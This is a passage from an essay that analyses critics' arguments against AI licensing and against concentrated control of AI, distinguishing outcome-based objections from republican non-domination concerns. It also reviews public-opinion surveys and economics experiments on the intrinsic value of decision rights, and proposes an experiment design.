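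The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for any policy, including licensing, that limits how many people can get powerful AI. Most of their reasons concern results. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that criminals would ignore a license requirement, and that training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that if many products relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

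They also make an argument about legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Licenses to develop AI are one of their examples. The argument resembles Forst's right to justification, and it passes the test only while reasonable people can doubt the benefits of licensing. Suppose licensing would prevent a catastrophe, but half the country reasonably doubted it. The state still could not justify the license to the doubters, so the complaint would stand. If the evidence later became so strong that nobody could reasonably doubt it, the complaint would disappear.

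Narayanan and Kapoor also report that, in their experience, many of the scholars and advocates who fought California's AI safety bill in 2024 mainly felt that the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, because they found its reasons so unconvincing. This is an impression from taking part in the debate, not a survey. But if they are right, some critics who argued about results in public cared more about whether the government was overstepping its authority.

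In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan list three features that make a government measure extraordinary:

- it responds to predicted harm rather than demonstrated harm;
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool somebody else might misuse;
- it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

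Objecting to measures because they restrict people who are not responsible is libertarian, and objecting because they bypass normal lawmaking is close to republican. A republican would go further, because Congress could follow every normal procedure and still pass a law that let one official ban any model. Kapoor and Narayanan think each feature only means that the measure needs a better justification. They think "the main question" is whether such measures would produce better outcomes than improving ordinary policymaking, so evidence of good outcomes should count for a lot with them. Their fear of a slippery slope is also a forecast, that governments that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to control open models, and then perhaps published research.

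The open letter of July 2026, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), bases its argument even more heavily on results. Companies wrote it when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The signatories expect open models to lower costs, increase competition, help defenders find security flaws and keep America ahead. They concede that open weights carry real risks. They also warn that closed models leave "critical technology in the hands of a few providers", but they seem to treat this as another bad result, since they list it alongside weaker competition and single points of failure.

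The opponents' point about lock-in comes closer to the republican objection. An organization that runs a model on its own computers does not depend on one provider's goodwill, and it might value that independence even if the provider had always treated it well. But this is a complaint about companies' power, not the government's.

### Complaints about officials nobody can overrule

In response to the government's treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that neither "this president, or any president" should have sole control over the release of new models. Its objection therefore applies even to presidents it would trust. The Center also allowed that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. So it came close to granting that the power had been used well in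 this case, but still objected to the president having sole control.

Its article also argues that Congress had given the president no explicit authority to license models, which is a complaint about legitimacy, and that the administration had a history of punishing its critics, which is a reason to expect abuse. A reader who trusted Trump could dismiss the point about his record, but would still have to explain why one person should have this power.

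Stephen Pimentel, an engineer and essayist, comes closest to applying the test himself. In *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), published in the conservative outlet The Blaze, he asks readers to assume that the agencies reviewing AI models are "serious, technically capable, and acting in good faith". He accepts that the cyber threats are real, but still asks how much technical judgment a republic should hand over to its security agencies when the criteria, benchmarks and threshold for review are all secret. He has not quite granted that the review will work well, since honest and capable officials can fail, but his remaining objection is mostly about accountability.

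Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mostly ask for the rule of law in their articles on Fable, rather than arguing as Nozick did. The day after Lutnick's letter, Frazier (2026) wrote in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* that the country again faced the question of "how to constrain the exercise of arbitrary power". He thinks people should be able to find out which rules apply to them and adjust their behavior in advance, and that officials should act only where they have clear authority. Dean Ball later made a similar complaint.

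Frazier's standards are close to Lovett's conditions for non-arbitrary power, though he also wants Congress to write the rules. He adds that the rule of law is good for economic growth. If improvised orders were better for growth, he would have to drop that point, but he could keep the rest of his argument.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, also from Cato, is harder to classify. He dislikes formal approval of AI models and expects it to lead to capture and political favoritism. But he thinks the informal system may be worse, because a formal one would at least provide public reasons, appeals and accountability to Congress. He complains that there are "few or no checks" on the White House's power and that this power will be "ripe for abuse". The missing checks could be his real complaint or just his evidence that abuse is likely. If they are only evidence, this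 objection fails once we assume there will be no abuse.

The same doubt applies to his October article, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026). Londoño warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits", and that this puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. He may mean that officials will probably censor people, or only that they could.

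Kristian Stout's worry is clearly a prediction. On the day Trump signed the executive order, Stout praised it for rejecting mandatory licensing, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). But he feared that the voluntary review could "grow teeth later", favor large companies and slow innovation. After Lutnick's letter ten days later, other critics could write about a power that an official was already using.

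The Center for American Progress, Frazier and Londoño all want Congress to set rules, and none argues that the government should have no power to restrict a dangerous model. Howard, like Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects licensing itself, and his case depends much more on results. This makes sense because a complaint about missing checks is a reason to add them, so someone who opposes any license needs a different argument.

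### Complaints about companies

Konwinski's essay of July 2026 is about private laboratories. He objects that scientists increasingly need permission from a few people at a few companies to work at the frontier. He grants that many of the laboratories' leaders are thoughtful people dealing with hard problems, but says that "good intentions are not a governance system". This is clearly a republican objection, because it doesn't depend on those leaders using their power badly.

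A license that required companies to give independent researchers access on fair terms might answer much of Konwinski's complaint about permission, so the complaint is not an argument against licensing itself. He also argues from innovation, national competitiveness and safety, since more researchers would catch more mistakes. Those arguments would fail if one secretive laboratory proved both the safest and the most inventive, but his complaint about permission would still apply.

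*All Watched Over* rejects control by the government, by a safety-conscious laboratory and by AI itself. Its refusal to accept AI dictators, "benevolent or otherwise", is a concise statement of the republican view. But the post also appeals to the history of security scares. It says that there really were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and terrorists in the years before Edward Snowden's leaks, but that in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it. This second argument depends on weighing the loss of freedom against the gain in security, and someone could do the same for AI and reach the opposite conclusion.

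Even the post's praise for checks and balances is partly about results. The author credits them, rather than saintly presidents, for the United States having "survived and thrived" for 250 years. Someone who valued checks only for that reason would give them up if a country without them did better.

### How the arguments combine

The next table shows how much each text relies on each kind of argument. The entries are judgments about emphasis, and another reader might judge a few of them differently.

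| Text | Bad results | Likely abuse | Legitimacy | Libertarian rights | Unchecked power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard, 2023 | Main | Some | Some | – | Some |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Main | – | Some | – | – |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026 | Main | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Microsoft and other signatories | Main | – | – | – | Some |
| International Center for Law & Economics | Main | Main | – | – | – |
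| Londoño, July | Some | Main | Some | – | Some |
| Center for American Progress | – | Main | Some | – | Main |
| Frazier | Some | – | Main | – | Main |
| The Blaze | Some | – | – | – | Main |
| Konwinski | Main | – | Some | – | Main |
| *All Watched Over* | Some | Some | – | – | Main |

The libertarian column is nearly empty. State legislators have used that argument more directly in their right-to-compute laws than these essayists have.

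Combining arguments is a sensible way to persuade people with different values, but it makes it hard for readers to tell what would change the author's mind. If a licensing agency did well for ten years, the signatories of the open letter should withdraw nearly everything they said. The Center for American Progress could withdraw its prediction of abuse and still object to one person having sole control.

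### Who stands to gain

Many of these authors have money at stake. By early August, 235 companies had signed the open letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, and Amazon, which rents computers to them. Fortune asked whether the companies were sincere in the headline of *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed. *All Watched Over* grew out of a discussion with OpenAI's Sam Altman, though its author says the views are not the company's.

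The companies that did not sign at first had interests too. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that OpenAI and Google joined only after their absence had become news. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It said it had never advocated banning such models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The signatories defended distillation as an ordinary technique. Both positions suit the businesses of those who hold them. So does support for licensing, since a license can protect established companies from new rivals. Howard pointed out that many of the 2023 white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

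None of this shows that anyone's argument is wrong. If Nvidia's lawyers pointed out that a licensing bill gave applicants no right of appeal, anyone could check by reading the bill. An author's interests matter more when readers have to take a claim on trust, such as the signatories' prediction that restrictions on open models would drive innovation overseas. The signatories probably know more about this than most readers, but they also have a reason to mention only the evidence that helps them. We should be more suspicious of interested parties when they forecast results than when they describe who has power under a law.

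Interests can also explain what an author leaves out. The signatories warn against dependence on a few providers of closed models. They do not discuss the power of the companies that rent out the computers large open models need, and several of those companies signed.

### What does the public think?

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, ran nine small polls on social media. He asked whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone or let a single group monopolize it with a ten-year head start. The group was a corporation, a government or a multinational body, and he polled each version on three platforms. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

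The people who answered had chosen to take part, and many presumably followed Buterin because they already liked decentralized technology. Respondents also had no assurance that the monopolist would behave well, so anyone who expected every monopolist to abuse its position would choose delay, even without objecting to unchecked power in itself. The question also left out the fact that somebody would have to enforce the delay.

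Representative surveys of Americans have asked different questions, and they show strong support for regulation. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In August, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). A 2025 Gallup survey, cited in the campaign group Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), found that 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

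But only 36% of respondents to a January 2026 Fox News poll were confident that the government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans, a change that came after a Republican took over the White House. Someone who objected to an office's unchecked power would have no reason to change their mind when a new president took office. However, Pew asked whether the government would regulate effectively, so the answers were bound to reflect people's expectations of whoever was in charge.

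People distrust companies as well. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports another 2026 poll, in which voters worried more about big technology companies than about big government, though very conservative voters worried more about government, by 11 points. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports a July YouGov survey of 1,275 adults, which also found that people thought large technology companies had too much power. The group that released the survey represents small technology companies, so it had an interest in the result.

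Yet much of the same public would let companies overrule the government on some questions. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults that ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, commissioned in February, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. In the survey, 67% thought companies had a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagreed. By 53% to 29%, people would let AI companies refuse uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The examples probably affected the answers. People who dislike surveillance may have supported Anthropic because of what it refused to do, and might have answered differently if a company had refused to help with disaster relief.

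None of these surveys asked people whom they would want in control of AI if every candidate would do the job equally well, so we cannot tell how many respondents object to unchecked power itself and how many just expect someone to misuse it. Laboratory experiments can better separate the two objections, because researchers can hold the results fixed and change only who decides.

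## Do people value freedom from control apart from its results?

Economists have found that people will give up money to keep control of a decision, but their reasons are less clear. They may dislike being under someone else's control, as republicans would expect, but they may also enjoy choosing or having control over other people.

### The price of staying in charge

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) measured how much people value the right to decide, apart from its results. They studied pairs of people, mostly students, in Zurich. One person in each pair, the principal, began with the right to run a project. Whoever ran it chose between two versions and set an effort level, which was the percentage chance of success. Effort cost that person money, and in most rounds the two people preferred different versions.

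The principal could hand the project to the other person, the agent. Without knowing what effort the agent had chosen, she named the lowest effort she would accept. He took over if he had chosen at least that much. Her best strategy was to name the effort at which she would be equally happy to keep the project or hand it over.

In one round, success was worth 220 points to the principal if she picked the version and 190 if the agent did, while failure was worth 100. If she kept the project, her best plan was an effort of 60%, which cost 36 points and left her with 136 on average. An agent's effort of 40% would also give her 136 on average, so a principal who cared only about her average payoff would accept it. A principal who held out for 50% would turn down offers worth nearly 145 points to keep a project worth 136.

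She might do that because she disliked risk. To allow for this, the researchers later showed the principals the same gambles as plain lotteries, without saying where they came from. One lottery had the payoffs from keeping the project, and the other had those from handing it over at the lowest effort the principal would accept. For each lottery, the principals named the smallest certain sum they would take instead. If being in charge had no value of its own, the two sums should have matched. The 69 principals valued the handover lottery 16.7% more on average, and its average payoff was 7.1% higher, so they had been giving up money to stay in charge.

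The researchers also checked whether people just trusted their own luck. That was probably not the reason, because about 91% of the principals were unwilling to pay anything to roll the dice that settled their payoffs.

In two of the ten rounds, both people gained equally from either version, so the agent, a little like a kind master, had no reason to pick one that was worse for the principal. Principals valued control more in these rounds than in the rounds where interests clashed most. This seems to support the republican view, but Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy a decision more when it also helps someone else.

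The principal's decision also affected the agent's pay, so she may have been paying for power over him. Bartling and colleagues quote Adam Smith's view that slave owners in a democracy would never abolish slavery, because people love to dominate. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the principals were motivated more by a desire to dominate or by a desire not to have a master.

### Choice, power and other people

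In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) tried to separate the desire to have a choice, the desire for power over others, and the desire not to have others decide for you. An earlier version of their paper, *Freedom, Power and Interference*, gives the example of a trip to the cinema. If John picks the film for himself and his siblings, he has a choice, he has power over what they watch, and they do not decide for him. If the cinema is showing only one film, he loses the choice and the power, but his siblings still do not decide for him.

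The experiment, run with 244 students in Cologne, used cards instead of films. In each pair, one player bid for the right to pick a card that would determine both players' pay. In a typical round, one card paid the bidder 75 points and the other 25. The bidder learned which was which only after the bidding. A bidder who won could pick the better card. If the bidder lost, the other player picked without knowing which card the bidder wanted, so the bidder had an even chance of either payoff. Winning was therefore worth 25 points to someone indifferent to risk.

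After allowing for each player's attitude to risk, Neri and Rommeswinkel estimated that the players overbid by about 20% of the difference between the two payoffs, or 10 points in this round.

In some rounds the other player would earn the same whichever card the bidder picked, so winning gave the bidder no power over the other player. Bids in these rounds were not significantly different. In another version of the game, the winner had only one card to take, which always gave him the higher payoff, so winning only stopped the other player from choosing for him. People overbid about as much as before, which suggests that they mainly disliked having someone else decide.

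A model based on that dislike was the best fit for 56% of bidders in the versions with a choice of cards and 77% in the version without one. But the 56% could equally reflect a liking for choice, since both motives predict the same bids in those versions, and the 77% comes from only 22 people. Neri and Rommeswinkel also acknowledge inferring the dislike by comparing bids with answers to separate questions about lotteries, so other differences between the two tasks may have contributed.

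Their definition of interference also differs greatly from domination. It measures how much you would learn about your own outcome by learning what the other person wants. Suppose a master interferes with you if he is hostile and leaves you alone if he is friendly. The measure is 1 if he is equally likely to be either, about 0.08 if there is a 1% chance that he is hostile, and zero if he is certain to be friendly, even though the law still lets him do what he likes to you. (It is also zero if he is certain to be hostile, because you would learn nothing new.) In Cologne, a losing bidder always had his card picked by someone else, so the bids can't show whether he would have minded a power that the other player never used.

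### A right with no use

Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, had 107 people in Hamburg adjust the odds of one lottery until they liked it exactly as much as another. She later showed them the same pairs and asked how much they would pay, up to 20 points (€1), to choose between them. The right to choose should have been worthless, since they liked both lotteries equally, but they offered something in 52% of cases, and those offers averaged about 10 points.

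People who did not buy the right had the choice made for them by a computer, by another participant, or by another participant who knew how they felt about risk. Half the rounds presented the payoffs as gains. The others gave people 250 points and presented the payoffs as losses from that sum, although they would end up with the same amounts. These are the average offers, in points, from the 95 people who offered something at least once:

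| Who would choose otherwise | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| A computer | 6.50 | 4.46 |
| Another participant | 5.85 | 5.94 |
| A participant who knew their attitude to risk | 6.90 | 7.46 |

When the payoffs looked like gains, it made no significant difference whether a person or a computer would choose. Meemann concluded that people mainly wanted to decide for themselves, and that they disliked another person's interference only when they faced losses. This conflicts with the Cologne result. She also reports a 2020 experiment in which Ferreira and colleagues replaced the human agent with a computer program. They also found that people wanted to rely on themselves rather than be independent of others.

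None of these preferences seems very stable. People offered an average of 4.94 points in the gains rounds when those came first and 7.93 when they came after the losses, a bigger difference than most in the table. If people's dislike of another person's control depends on whether someone describes the same money as a gain or a loss, it only weakly supports a theory of freedom.

People offered more when more money was at stake, about 7.7 points compared with 4.6. In Zurich, too, doubling the payoffs roughly doubled the value people placed on control, so they were not just paying a small fixed sum for the pleasure of deciding. But the largest possible payoff there was about 34 Swiss francs, so we can't infer what people would give up to keep an AI agency from having power over their speech or work.

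In the loss rounds, people offered less for the right to choose when the possible losses were larger. Meemann thinks they wanted to avoid responsibility for a bad result. Losing €11 is a poor model of a catastrophe, so supporters of central AI control can't safely assume that people would feel the same about one.

All three experiments measure what people would pay, so they can't show whether anyone believes that no benefit could justify unchecked power. Someone who gives up 7% of their expected earnings to stay in charge might still accept an unchecked agency that greatly reduced the risk of extinction.

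### Opposition at any price

Psychologists have looked for people who oppose something regardless of its consequences. In 2016 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported a survey of Americans about genetically modified food. In the survey, 64% opposed it, and 71% of those opponents wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These "absolutists", as the researchers called them, were also more disgusted than other people by the idea of eating such food.

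Edward Royzman and colleagues doubted that most of them were absolutists. Someone who believes the food is dangerous may agree that it should be banned "no matter what" without imagining a case in which it is safe. Royzman's group argued that many such people relent when the question truly rules out the harms. If so, some of the opposition came from a belief about results that a researcher's brief assurance was not enough to change.

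Inbar and other colleagues later asked a similar question about AI. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, they report that most participants did not oppose the uses they were asked about, which were art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. But most opponents said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. In a revised version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in every case except, apparently, chatbots.

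Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) also summarizes an analysis of 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headline writers treated AI as a moral issue slightly more than they did vaccines or genetically modified food, and this moral framing of AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

Royzman's doubt applies here too, since someone who distrusts AI companies may not seriously imagine that AI has proved beneficial. But *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* also provides some evidence from behavior. In a further study, earlier participants returned, some of them 573 days later, for a task in which using AI would help. People whose moral objection had been one standard deviation stronger used AI 42% less. That suggests a lasting conviction, though a person can avoid AI and still think that some benefit could justify letting others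 use it.

In the same research, people with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms. The same may be true of some critics of AI licensing, whose published arguments are mostly about results. If so, rebutting their forecasts would not change their minds.

However, someone can object absolutely to AI art without objecting to unchecked power. A person who wants AI art banned whatever the consequences might welcome letting one official ban it with no right of appeal.

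Questions about weapons come closer to the subject of control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measured what it calls principled opposition by asking people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. But people who expect the weapons to kill the wrong people might find them unacceptable for that reason. The researchers accept that testing whether opposition depends on results would take questions that vary how well the weapons perform and how many civilians they harm. Even then, the answers would be about control by machines, while a republican also objects to a human commander whom nobody can check.

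### How to test for non-domination

A direct test would keep the chance of interference the same and change only who controls it. Suppose each participant writes a short political opinion for others to read, and one of these could block it:

- a machine that blocks texts at random;
- an editor who may block any text for any reason;
- an editor who must follow a published rule that the researchers wrote;
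- an editor who must follow a rule that the participants voted for and can change.

In the last two versions, a referee would reverse any decision that broke the rule. Participants would say how much pay they would give up to remove the machine or editor and guarantee publication.

A power that nobody uses is hard to study. If the researchers made the editor promise to block nothing, and enforced the promise, they would take the power away. They would have to leave the editor free to block texts and reward participants for accurately estimating the chance that theirs would be blocked. They could then set the machine to block with the same probability. If a participant estimated a 5% chance, and would pay €3 to remove the editor but only €1 to remove the machine, the likelihood of being blocked would not explain the extra €2.

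| What people care about | What they would pay, at the same chance of being blocked |
|---|---|
| Only the chance of being blocked | The same in all four versions |
| Not having another person decide | More to remove any editor than to remove the machine |
| Effective rules, as in Lovett's theory | More to remove the unrestricted editor than either of the others |
| Control over the rules, as in Pettit's | Less to remove the editor bound by the participants' rule than either of the others |

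The researchers could also let participants send the editor a note or a small gift before the decision. If people flattered the unrestricted editor and softened their opinions, but did neither when a referee could overrule the editor, they would be acting like the slave who learns his master's moods. This result would be informative even if the editor never blocked anything.

No experimental result could settle whether unchecked power is wrong. If participants paid nothing extra to remove the unrestricted editor, Pettit could answer that people can get used to a master, and if they paid a lot, his critics could call it an irrational fear, like the fear of flying. But republicans use our reactions to the kind master and the lightly governed colony as evidence for their view, and that evidence would be weaker if people turned out to care only about the chance of interference.

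The researchers could test whether a good record would change people's minds by showing half the participants several hundred earlier texts, none of which the unrestricted editor had blocked. These participants should think blocking less likely and so pay less to remove the editor. The researchers would then check whether they would still pay more than they would to remove a machine with the same, lower chance of blocking them. If so, they object to something about the editor that good behavior cannot fix; otherwise, the good record has removed their objection. The researchers could repeat the test with a company that can cut off the participant's AI writing assistant, and with an agency that can order the company to do so.
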